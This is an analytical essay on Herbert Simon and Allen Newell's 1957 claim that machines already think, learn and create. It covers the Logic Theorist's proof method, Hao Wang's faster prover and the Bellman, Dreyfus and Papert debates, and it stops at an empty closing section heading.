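# Simon and Newell's 1957 claim that machines already think, learn and create

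## What Simon said in November 1957

On 14 November 1957 the American social scientist Herbert Simon told an audience in Pittsburgh that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a younger colleague. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years, and the best known was that a computer would become world chess champion. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did so in the following decade. Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite the talk as an example of overconfidence.

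### The occasion

Simon spoke at the banquet of the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research uses mathematical methods to improve decisions in organisations. It took shape during the Second World War, when scientists working for the Royal Air Force and in the United States studied how to improve military operations. The society's journal printed the talk early in 1958 as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with a note that Simon had presented it but the content was joint work. The note cites the line in Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands as a precedent.

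Simon was 41 and had come to computers from the study of organisations. According to a short biography by INFORMS, the successor to the society he was addressing, he earned a degree in political science at Chicago, published his first major book, on administrative behaviour, in 1947, then joined the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and consulted for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954 and began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols.

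Newell was 30 and held positions at Carnegie and RAND. Laird and Rosenbloom write in *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992) that as a physics student he had taken every class given by George Pólya, a mathematician who taught problem solving through rules of thumb. From the autumn of 1955, he worked steadily on using computer simulation to understand the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

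People often get the occasion of the chess forecast wrong. Simon made it in a dinner speech in November 1957, but the chess programmer Hans Berliner, in a reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, placed it in Simon's 1956 inaugural address as the society's president. The page *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* at Boys Who Cried AI, a website about failed predictions, dates the forecast to 1958, when the printed version appeared, and gives 1968 as its deadline. Counted from the speech, the ten years ended in November 1967.

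### From pins to problems without a method

Early in the talk, Simon gave a history of the computer and joked that its real inventor was the economist Adam Smith. He took the story from the writings of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of calculating engines. *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019), on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints it. A French government committee had engaged the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce logarithmic and trigonometric tables on an unheard-of scale. Prony saw that he would not live to finish them, even with three or four experienced helpers. At a bookseller's, he opened *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, where Smith describes pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. He set up two workshops to do the same calculations separately, so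 that each checked the other.

Prony could do this because the method of differences turns filling a table into repeated addition. A biography of Babbage in the University at Buffalo's course reader *What is a computer?* (2007) gives the example of the formula n² + n + 41, which produces 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 as n runs from 0 to 4. The gaps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the gaps between the gaps are always 2. So the next gap is 8 + 2 = 10, and the next entry is 61 + 10 = 71. The person adding doesn't need to know the formula. Babbage's first small engine, completed in 1822, produced this sequence at about 60 terms every five minutes.

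Simon said that Prony's workshops gave Babbage the idea that machinery could replace the clerks, and that Babbage went on to invent the digital computer, including the "conditional transfer", an instruction that lets an intermediate result determine what the machine does next. This account is probably too simple. The Buffalo biography agrees that Prony influenced Babbage strongly, but says Babbage first thought of calculating by machine around 1812, because of errors in existing tables. The historian Lorraine Daston calls the sequence from pins to logarithms to computers familiar, and argues that the shared history of divided labour and mechanical intelligence did not start or end there.

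Prony's clerks did not have to work out how to do the job, because somebody else had already reduced it to a routine. Simon's talk was mainly about work for which nobody had a routine.

He and Newell called a problem *well-structured* if a person can state it explicitly and in numbers, and can solve it by a known and feasible computation. Every other problem is *ill-structured*. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, they give several reasons a problem can be ill-structured. Its variables may not be numbers. An executive who drafts a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers". Its goal may be too vague to measure, as when someone has to judge the quality of an educational system or the effectiveness of a public relations department. And for most practical problems, they said, no algorithm (a procedure guaranteed to solve every problem of a given kind)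 is available. Chess also counts as ill-structured, even though its rules and goal are exact. A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but this is not feasible because no machine could finish.

Simon told his audience of operations researchers that most of the decisions executives face, and certainly most of the important ones, were towards the ill-structured end, where operations research had made little progress. The field had done more for factory managers and production-scheduling clerks than for vice-presidents and boards.

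Simon said that *heuristic* problem solving would change this. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search for a solution without guaranteeing one; a chess player who looks first at checks and captures is using one. *The Use of Heuristic Programming in Management Science*, an early survey for the same kind of reader, defines heuristics as principles that reduce search "on the average", so a rule can sometimes send the searcher the wrong way. Simon announced that he and his colleagues now had "the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, which they could use both to understand how people think and to program a computer to go through the same processes. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans", he concluded, since any large, fast computer could be programmed to show them.

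Newell and Simon presented the theory itself separately, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), written with J. C. Shaw, their collaborator at RAND. They wanted the theory to predict how a problem solver performs on specified tasks, explain which processes and mechanisms produce that performance, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving.

### The programs offered as evidence

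Simon hedged this part of the talk more than its later reputation suggests. He called his assertions "very strong", said he did not have time to give the detailed evidence for them, and warned that successful programs of the kind were "still very few". He added the qualification "at least in a limited area" to his claim that researchers knew how to program computers to solve such problems and to learn to solve them.

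Simon described two programs in some detail. One, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell figures representing the letter O from figures representing A. The other, the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and Shaw, searched for proofs of theorems in elementary logic. He stressed that it discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, which a simple algorithm could do. He and his colleagues were also using it to predict how people behave when they work on the same problems.

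Simon listed his other examples briefly. At least one computer was designing small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music. Simon believed it used the counterpoint of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and a competent judge had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. Other centres were researching translation and pattern recognition.

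This evidence is uneven. Simon knew the Logic Theorist first-hand, but he was relaying other people's judgment of the music, and "the rudiments of chess" is a modest achievement to report just before forecasting a world champion. The examples also differ from the problems he began with. A proof is either valid or not, a chess game ends in a known result, and a motor has to meet its specification. None of the programs he described in any detail had to work towards a goal as vague as a good school system or draft anything like a sick-leave policy. They show progress mainly on problems that are ill-structured because no practical algorithm exists. The examples leave open whether the same methods would work on problems whose goal is itself unclear.

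### The forecasts and the famous passage

On the strength of these programs, and of the speed at which research was moving, Simon said he was willing to make four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
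4. Most theories in psychology would take the shape of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Some quotations cut the fourth forecast short. The version on Conversable Economist stops at "qualitative statements", which makes the forecast almost empty, since any psychological theory written in ordinary prose consists of qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the whole sentence, which makes the bold prediction that psychologists would state their theories as programs, or at least as descriptions of programs. Simon meant this literally. Decades later he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he regarded the mind as a computer in more than a metaphorical sense, and that programs that simulate thought are theories just as much as the differential equations of physics are.

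The famous passage comes directly after the list. Simon said that he did not aim to surprise or shock anyone, if that were still possible in an age of nuclear fission and prospective space travel. He then said that "the simplest way" to summarise the situation was to say that machines already thought, learned and created. So he offered the sentence as a summary of the programs he had just described. He made the prediction about the full range of human problems immediately afterwards, which helps to explain why later readers so often treat the whole passage as one claim.

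### Three claims and what would test them

It is really two claims, and the numbered forecasts make a third. They need different evidence.

The *present claim* is that machines of 1957 already thought, learned and created. It could be tested at the time against what that year's programs did. But the evidence also depends on what the three verbs mean, so a reader can accept every reported result and still reject the description. When Bellman complained that Simon and Newell had left the terms undefined, they answered, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein report, that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people. That answer made the claim harder to defend, although the claim requires only that some machines did these things, at any level of skill.

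The *range forecast* is that machines would come to handle every kind of problem to which people have applied their minds. The phrase "a visible future" suggests one that a person in 1957 could already make out, but it gives no date, so the absence of such machines in 1967 or 1997 does not strictly refute the forecast. A long stall would still count against it, because Simon also said that the machines' abilities would increase rapidly. The forecast concerns the range of problems handled, not consciousness or feeling, so a machine with no inner life could fulfil it. "Handle" is loose, because Simon did not say whether a machine had to do the work as well as an expert or merely passably. The best evidence for the forecast would be machines that deal with one kind of problem after another, including vague and verbal ones, and the best evidence against it would be a kind of problem that machines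 kept failing to handle.

The *ten-year forecasts* are the easiest to check, at least in principle, because they have a deadline. To check the chess forecast, one only has to look up who held the title in November 1967. The others require some judgement. Somebody has to decide which theorems are important, which critics count and how much praise amounts to "considerable aesthetic value". Testing the forecast about psychology would require a survey of the theories psychologists were using.

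The success or failure of one of these claims is little evidence about the others. All four dated forecasts could fail because Simon misjudged the speed of progress, and the range forecast could still come true decades later. The four could also have come true on time without showing that the range forecast was right, since a machine that was chess champion and proved theorems might be no help to the executive who has to write a sick-leave policy.

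## Whether the programs of 1957 thought, learned and created

### Bellman's letter and the reply

Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND, as Newell and Shaw did, had introduced dynamic programming, a method that breaks a large decision problem into a sequence of smaller ones. His letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), arrived on 20 March 1958, according to *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk. Bellman opened by mockingly advising anyone who wants honour as a prophet in their own lifetime to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. The joke works because one successful machine is enough to refute a forecast of "never", while a forecaster who said "soon" can keep asking for more time. The complaint is fair to the range forecast but less fair to the ten-year forecasts,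 which set a deadline.

Bellman's objection to the claim that machines already think, learn and create was more serious. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein report, he thought Simon was spreading "mysticism" by using mental terms for machines. He called it "irresponsible" to do so without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell answered him in *Reply* (1958), where they took up the charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They wrote that "think", "learn" and "create" meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

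That answer holds them to the ordinary standard, so they could no longer rely on a technical sense in which engineers might agree that a machine "thinks". But because the standard is "behavior", they had to show only that a machine behaves in the right way, not that it has inner experience. They left open how much behaviour is enough. People call it thinking when a child works out a sum and when a mathematician spends ten years on a proof. On a weak reading, the present claim is only that some machines did something we would call thinking, learning or creating if a person did it. On a strong reading, it is that machines did these things the way people do, and with something like the same range. The sentence in the address commits them only to the weak reading, but the "exactly" in the reply suggests the strong one.

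### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist. In January 1956 he told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, although no machine could yet run it. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that the program's designers had planned to work on geometry but switched to logic because they did not want to simulate diagrams and eyesight. They first tested the program by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each play the part of a component. RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof in August 1956.

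The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise deriving mathematics from logic. They concern statements built from letters such as p and q with "not", "or" and "implies". The program started with five axioms, which are statements assumed true without proof. One of them is "(p or p) implies p". It also started with a definition of "p implies q" as shorthand for "not-p or q".

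The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, and it had three kinds of move:

- Substitution: look for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its letters. If there is one, the proof is finished.
- Detachment: to prove B, look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". Proving A then becomes the new problem.
- Chaining: to prove "A implies C", look for a known theorem "A implies B", which leaves "B implies C" to prove. The program could also start from the other end, with a known "B implies C".

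When a new problem matched no known theorem on the list, the program put it aside and later tried to reduce it in the same way. The number of open problems grew quickly, so the program needed filters. A similarity test compared rough features of two expressions, such as how many different letters they had and how deeply they were nested, and the program skipped pairs that were too unlike. In *LT Revisited*, O'Rorke (1989) points out another filter, which limited detachment and chaining to known theorems that were themselves implications. When he removed this restriction from his copy of the program, it proved a few more theorems.

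Theorem 2.01 shows the simplest case. It states that if p implies its own falsehood, then p is false:

1. The goal is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p".
2. The program takes the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and puts not-p in place of p. The result is "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". Rewriting it gives the goal.

Most proofs take more searching. O'Rorke works through theorem 2.17, "(not-q implies not-p) implies (p implies q)", which needs all three moves. Without being told which axioms to use or in what order, the program first chains forward with the axiom "(p or q) implies (q or p)" to get from "not-q implies not-p" to "p implies not-not-q". To get from there to "p implies q", it uses detachment on another axiom, which reduces the problem to "not-not-q implies q". This is theorem 2.14, which is already on the list,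 so a substitution finishes the proof.

### Thirty-eight theorems, and a program that proved all of them

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, in order, and reported in 1957 that it had proved 38. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, and it stopped without proving theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory. But Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that its methods could not prove one theorem however long it ran, and they believed the same of another.

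Moews and Shrager confirmed this result by running the version of the program that Newell and Simon had published in 1956, which until then people had only carried out by hand. After some repairs, including one to a routine that could keep substituting forever, it proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. This was still fewer than its designers had expected in May 1956, when they suggested, based on hand simulations, that the program would prove the theorems of the chapter.

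The logician Hao Wang thought the Logic Theorist used the wrong method. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he described a program he wrote for an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958. It proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding input and output. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds, and theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove, took about six. The program then proved the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters in about 37 minutes, most of it spent on input and output.

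Wang's method involves no guessing. The program keeps one list of statements on the left of an arrow and another on the right, and the arrow means that if everything on the left is true, something on the right is true. Each rule removes one "not", "or" or other connective. To prove theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p", the program starts with "not-(p or q)" on the left and "not-p" on the right. It removes each "not" by moving the rest of the statement across the arrow, which puts "p or q" on the right and p on the left. It then splits "p or q" into p and q. Since p is now on both sides, the theorem holds. If any branch ends with no letter on both sides, the statement is not a theorem, and the program prints a disproof.

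Wang wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had taken a butcher's knife to a chicken and failed to kill it. They had set algorithms aside, arguing that truth tables do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense and that an automatic procedure that did would need thousands of years for theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had compared their heuristics with a particularly bad algorithm. He granted that people would call his own comparison unfair because the two approaches had different aims. The two computers also differed, but a faster JOHNNIAC would not have helped with the theorems that the Logic Theorist could not prove at all.

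Wang's result undercuts Simon's main example of heuristic problem solving. A practical algorithm did exist for this branch of logic, and Wang had it running within a year of the address. By Simon and Newell's own definitions, the problems in Simon's example were much closer to well-structured than they had supposed.

Newell and colleagues said in 1958, before Wang published, that they were modelling human thought and not trying to build the fastest prover. That is a reasonable defence, since a routine that no person follows does not compete with a theory of how people solve problems. But it makes the number of theorems proved less important as evidence than whether people search the way the program did, and in 1957 there was little evidence that they do. According to Moews and Shrager, the designers studied people proving theorems and then changed the program to fit. They added means-ends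 analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal and picks a step that reduces the difference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit the Logic Theorist itself with this method, but Moews and Shrager say it was added in the revisions. If so, the program that Simon described in November 1957 lacked a strategy that he and his colleagues soon considered central to human problem solving.

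On the weak reading, the Logic Theorist did think. It broke problems into smaller ones, abandoned approaches that failed and found proofs that nobody had given it. A teacher who watched a student do this would say the student was thinking. But if results are the only test, then Wang's routine, which got better results, also thought. Anyone who finds that absurd must care about how the program reached its answers, which leads to the strong reading. Simon and Newell did not have the evidence for that reading, because their program handled one small part of logic and did not yet search as the people they studied did.

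### What the program kept from one proof to the next

The Logic Theorist learned by adding theorems to its list. Once theorem 2.14 was on the list, the program could finish the proof of 2.17 in one step instead of proving 2.14 again. In an earlier paper also titled *Executable Archaeology*, about a 1963 version of the program, Shrager (2026) remarks that it can therefore "be said, in a sense, to learn".

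In the test with 52 theorems, the program could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove, so some of what it "learned" was given to it. O'Rorke compares this to learning from a teacher. Using unproved theorems was safe only because Whitehead and Russell had arranged a sequence of true theorems in which the later ones build on the earlier. A program that explored on its own and stored conjectures it had failed to prove would soon reason from false ones.

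O'Rorke measured how much the list helped. He rebuilt the program in three versions and gave each of them 92 problems from the first three chapters of *Principia*. One version learned nothing and always worked from the axioms. Another used rote learning, as the original did, and stored each theorem exactly as given. The third used explanation-based learning and stored the most general statement that each new proof established. The proof of 2.17, for example, still works if any other statement replaces "not-p", so this version stored the broader result. O'Rorke first ran all three versions with the restriction to implications and a limit of 15 subproblems per theorem. He then lifted the restriction and ran them again, once with the same limit and once with a limit of 200.

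| Version | Solved with up to 15 subproblems, restriction in place | Solved with up to 15 subproblems, restriction lifted | Solved with up to 200 subproblems, restriction lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 22 of 92 | 26 of 92 | 35 of 92 |
| Rote learning | 70 of 92 | 71 of 92 | 84 of 92 |
| Explanation-based learning | 73 of 92 | 74 of 92 | 84 of 92 |

Rote learning more than tripled the number of solutions in the first run and more than doubled it in the other two. At least within these limits, more searching did not make up for a lack of memory. Storing the more general result added little by comparison, and with a longer search it added no solutions, although it shortened some proofs.

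Storing theorems also had a drawback, because each one gave the rote learner another thing to try, and its search widened as the list grew. The original program made this worse by storing theorems that were only special cases of ones it already had. O'Rorke found that these entries never helped it reach a proof sooner.

This is learning on the weak reading, and of the three verbs, "learn" has the clearest support. Earlier results improved the program's performance by a large, measurable amount. The claim fails on the strong reading because, in the version that O'Rorke copied, the list of results grew but the search methods stayed as the programmers had written them. A student who works through 92 proofs also remembers the results, but usually gets better at choosing which approach to try as well.

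Other programs of the time did somewhat better at learning. Selfridge and Dinneen's letter recogniser learned to classify shapes, though only as A or O. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a better example, because it used its own games to adjust how it scored positions as well as to add to its store of facts. Shrager calls it arguably the first machine learning program, and the first system to learn by playing against itself. But what it learned was useful only in checkers.

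### A shorter proof and some music

The usual evidence that the Logic Theorist created something is its proof of theorem 2.85, which was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. This theorem was not part of the famous test of 52 theorems, which stops at 2.64. Simon sent the proof to Russell, who replied that he was delighted the work could "now be done by machinery" and wished that he and Whitehead had known before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". The blog Man Without Qualities quotes this reply from a biography of Simon in its post *Principia Mathematica* (2010).

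Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof in a note dated 13 January 1958 and listed "L. T." as the first author. Gigerenzer and Goldstein connect this with early German psychology, in which the subject of an experiment often published the article. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper, reportedly because a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth printing.

Later that year, the same three authors supplied, for one of the verbs, the kind of careful statement that Bellman had asked for. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a RAND paper of September 1958, they treated creative thinking as a special kind of problem solving. They called it creative to the extent that it meets one or more of these conditions:

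- The product is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the thinker's culture.
- The thinking is unconventional, and requires the thinker to change or reject accepted ideas.
- It takes high motivation and persistence, over a long time or at great intensity.
- The problem was vague at the start, so that part of the work was to formulate it.

The definition is broad, because a result has to be new only to the thinker and meeting one of the conditions is enough. A schoolchild who finds a well-known proof for herself counts as somewhat creative, and so does the Logic Theorist each time it proves a theorem it did not have before. Simon and Newell also had an interest in the answer, since they had said that machines create ten months before they wrote the definition.

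The proof of theorem 2.85 does well on novelty, since it was new even to Whitehead and Russell. Its value is harder to judge. Russell was pleased with it but the journal's editors were not, and finding a shorter proof than the one in *Principia* may not be very difficult. O'Rorke reports that his explanation-based version proved theorem 2.18 in one step from two axioms, while the book's proof is much longer. He notes that Whitehead and Russell had less reason than he did to care about efficient proof-finding. The proof does not clearly meet any of the other conditions. The program rejected no accepted idea, because it applied the rules it had. It persisted only in the sense that it kept searching until it succeeded or reached a limit, and "motivation" has no obvious meaning for it. The problem was not vague either, since the program received the full theorem in symbols.

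The ILLIAC's musical pieces were new, and the praise Simon passed on from one judge is some evidence that they had value. Composing is also a vaguer task than proving a theorem, because no rule settles whether a piece is good. But if the computer did use Palestrina's counterpoint, it was following conventions more than three centuries old. People had also turned the vague task into definite rules before the computer started.

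So the machines of 1957 did create on the weak reading, because they had made a few things that were new and that somebody valued. They did not create on the strong reading, and the clearest reason is the condition about vague problems. People doing creative work often have to decide what the problem is. In both of these cases the programmers had already decided that, and they gave the machine a problem that was ready to solve.

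## The forecast that machines would match the range of the human mind

### The argument behind the forecast

In his address, Simon went from a handful of programs to the whole range of human problems in two sentences. He and Newell never set out the steps in between, but their papers from the next few years suggest an argument like this:

1. *Same process:* existing programs solve problems by the same kind of process that people use.
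2. *No new process:* harder and vaguer problems need more of this process, not a different one.
3. *Pace:* research will go on moving quickly.

If all three premises are true, machines will before long handle every kind of problem that people handle.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced how Newell and Simon grew bolder about the premise that people and computers use the same processes. In 1961 they only postulated that a program made of elementary processes governs what a person does when solving a problem. By 1964 they saw "a growing body of evidence" that the elementary processes the brain uses in thinking closely resemble some of those built into computers.

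Newell, Shaw and Simon stated the premise that no new process was needed most clearly in their September 1958 RAND paper on creative thinking. They predicted there that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to get the extra problem-solving power they needed. Simon stated the premise about pace in the address itself, saying that the machines' abilities would "increase rapidly".

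The argument assumes that people think by the same processes as the programs, and it depends heavily on how much human thinking this covers. If it covers all thinking, machines need no new process to solve vague problems, because people already solve them without one. If it covers only some, a program's success in logic is little evidence that a machine could draft a sick-leave policy. The programs of 1957 could support only the claim that some human thinking works this way.

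In 1965 Simon gave the forecast a date, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is a stronger claim than the one in the address, since doing a person's work suggests doing it well enough to replace the person, and much work also needs hands and eyes. The date also made the premise about the pace of progress essential, because the forecast would be wrong if progress was too slow to meet the 1985 deadline.

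### Dreyfus's record of stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based his paper on an informal talk he gave at RAND in 1964. RAND published the paper in December 1965. Dreyfus began his review of the field with the famous passage and the ten-year forecasts, and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality".

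Dreyfus thought chess showed the problem best. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program in 1958, before they had finished debugging it. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The only improvement Dreyfus could find since 1956 was that machines could now play on a full-sized board, though they played badly.

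He found similar trouble elsewhere. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still could not reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. In most programs that recognised letters, the programmers had to specify which features to look for.

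Each time, Dreyfus saw "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He concluded that researchers were wrong to treat intelligence as a continuum along which they had only to keep moving. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He later returned to the point in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). The first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is to treat a limited early success as evidence that the last step will also succeed.

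This is a good objection to Simon's use of the pace premise. Researchers usually solve the easy parts of a problem first, so their early speed is a poor guide to later progress. But a slowdown does not show that a method has reached its limit. The same record would fit a method that worked but needed more time, better programs and larger computers.

### Papert's reply and the state of computer chess

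Seymour Papert, a researcher in artificial intelligence at MIT, made this case in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry draft dated January 1968. Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus had taken almost all his examples from early work reprinted in a 1963 anthology. He compared the field with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, while later specialists worked on narrow technical problems. An outsider who looked only for new aircraft might mistake this later work for stagnation.

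Papert's best evidence was a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter reprinted the game beside Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of the sentence, which described the programs he knew of in 1965, but it does less to support his conclusion that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. Within about two years, a program had clearly passed the level at which he had found them stuck.

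Papert described Greenblatt's program as playing creditable tournament chess, but it had not won the world championship by the forecast's deadline.

Papert also criticised Dreyfus for ignoring the size of computers. Dreyfus had classed checkers as an activity that computers could master and chess as one where they would make little headway. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position and 30 in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead then means following about 118,000 lines of play in checkers (7⁶) and 729 million in chess (30⁶). The difference is huge, but it is one of quantity. Chess programs reduced it by following only moves that a separate routine selected as plausible, and a faster machine could follow more of them.

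Dreyfus was also careless with such numbers. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with five moves per position, a search that deep would cover about 95 trillion lines of play. A computer examining a million lines a second would need three years to choose one move.

Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about Simon's honesty. Dreyfus accused Simon of hiding the chess program's failures and of publishing a 1962 article that made it seem a machine would soon be champion. According to Papert, Dreyfus had misread the article. Its "program" was a set of rules that people followed by hand to find winning combinations, and Simon did not claim that a champion machine was near. Four months later, in a paper that Dreyfus himself quoted, Simon and his colleagues described the existing chess programs as mediocre. So the charge of concealment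 looks weak, although Simon can still be criticized for his optimism.

### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus also tried to explain why progress had slowed. He argued that people avoid the difficulties facing programs by using three abilities that digital computers do not have.

He called one of them *fringe consciousness*, which meant taking things into account without attending to them. His example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus agreed that a computer could work through moves, which he called "counting out", but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which makes it unlikely that the player checked every piece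 and its defenders. Dreyfus argued that the player's background awareness of the whole board had drawn attention to the rook. If a fast unconscious search had found it, he asked, why did that search stop there, so that the player had to do the rest by slow conscious effort?

This challenges the same-process premise, because it means that part of human chess is not search. Papert replied that people's impressions of their own thinking are poor evidence of how it works. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. He also compared the routine that picks plausible moves with the player's first look at the board. His reply is a good answer to the claim that no machine could know where to look, but it does not establish the same-process premise. His objection to using a player's experience as evidence against search also applies to the evidence for it,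 because Newell and Simon had relied on what people reported while thinking aloud.

The next ability was telling the *essential from the accidental*. Dreyfus used Newell, Shaw and Simon's own work on a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles. The puzzles had twelve rules for changing one expression into another. The researchers classed eight as essential because they made large changes, such as turning "P or P" into "P". The other four made small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified puzzle that ignored the small changes, then used that solution as a plan for the full one.

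Dreyfus pointed out that people had sorted the rules before the program started. A second program written to do the sorting would need its own way to tell what mattered, and so would any program written to help that one. This is his strongest argument against the premise that no new process was needed, because it suggests that the programs worked only after a person had done an important part of the thinking.

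Papert answered that recognising what is essential depends on knowledge, so a program might fail because it lacked knowledge rather than because it was a computer. Learning also offers a way to avoid the regress, since Samuel's checkers program could already adjust how much importance it gave to different features without a further program to direct it. But Samuel had chosen the features it could use, and in 1965 nobody had shown that a program could learn what mattered in a problem as open-ended as designing a school system.

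Dreyfus's third ability was *tolerance of ambiguity*. "Stand near me", he wrote, may mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, but standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. The listener uses the situation to make the meaning just precise enough. He also borrowed Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows that the box is a child's toy box takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to give a computer every such fact, and Dreyfus added that even a complete list would take too long to search.

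He also thought the task was circular for a computer. The meaning of each word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as uncertain. If a program has to settle every word before it can settle any word, it can never start. This argument also challenges the no-new-process premise, and it matters a great deal for the range forecast because so many human problems involve language.

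Papert answered the charge of circularity with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be worked out first and then used to find the other, but together the equations give x = 100 and y = 1, and computers routinely solve such problems. The charge was mistaken, since mutual dependence does not make a problem impossible, but Papert had not shown how to write the equations for an English sentence. He admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical difficulty.

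Papert's broader complaint was that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine a method as evidence that none could exist. For example, Dreyfus had claimed that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which marks at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, would register the lines as equal. Papert replied that some real programs erred in the same direction as people.

### Simon's answer on vague problems

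Simon directly addressed the no-new-process premise in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), though he did not mention Dreyfus. He argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess becomes ill-structured over a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He said, with a little exaggeration, that the world contains no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised.

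His main example was an architect designing an original house. At the start, the architect has no definite test for a good design and no complete list of possible materials or shapes. But the task brings parts of the problem to mind. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. The architect can ask what system will keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, given how fast heat escapes through the walls. That is a fairly well-structured problem. After dealing with it, the architect moves on to another part of the design and sometimes has to revise an earlier decision.

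Simon proposed that a machine could work the same way by alternating between a problem solver and a recognition system. The problem solver would work on the small problem in front of it. The recognition system would notice familiar features, retrieve relevant facts from a large memory and change the problem accordingly. In chess, for example, it would recognise a pattern on the board and retrieve a move worth considering. This may also answer Dreyfus's question about the rook, since the player may have recognised a familiar pattern without having to search.

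The proposal makes the premise that no new processes are needed more believable, because it shows how a vague task can become a series of definite ones. But the recognition system has to do much of what Dreyfus said programs could not do, which is to select the facts that matter at a given moment from the many it stores. Simon admitted that existing programs lacked the very large memory this would require and that researchers had little experience of building one. His paper also left out the details of perception and language understanding, where Dreyfus thought the difficulties were greatest. Simon's conclusion that progress would need no "qualitatively different" mechanisms was therefore still a forecast.

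### Which of Dreyfus's objections held

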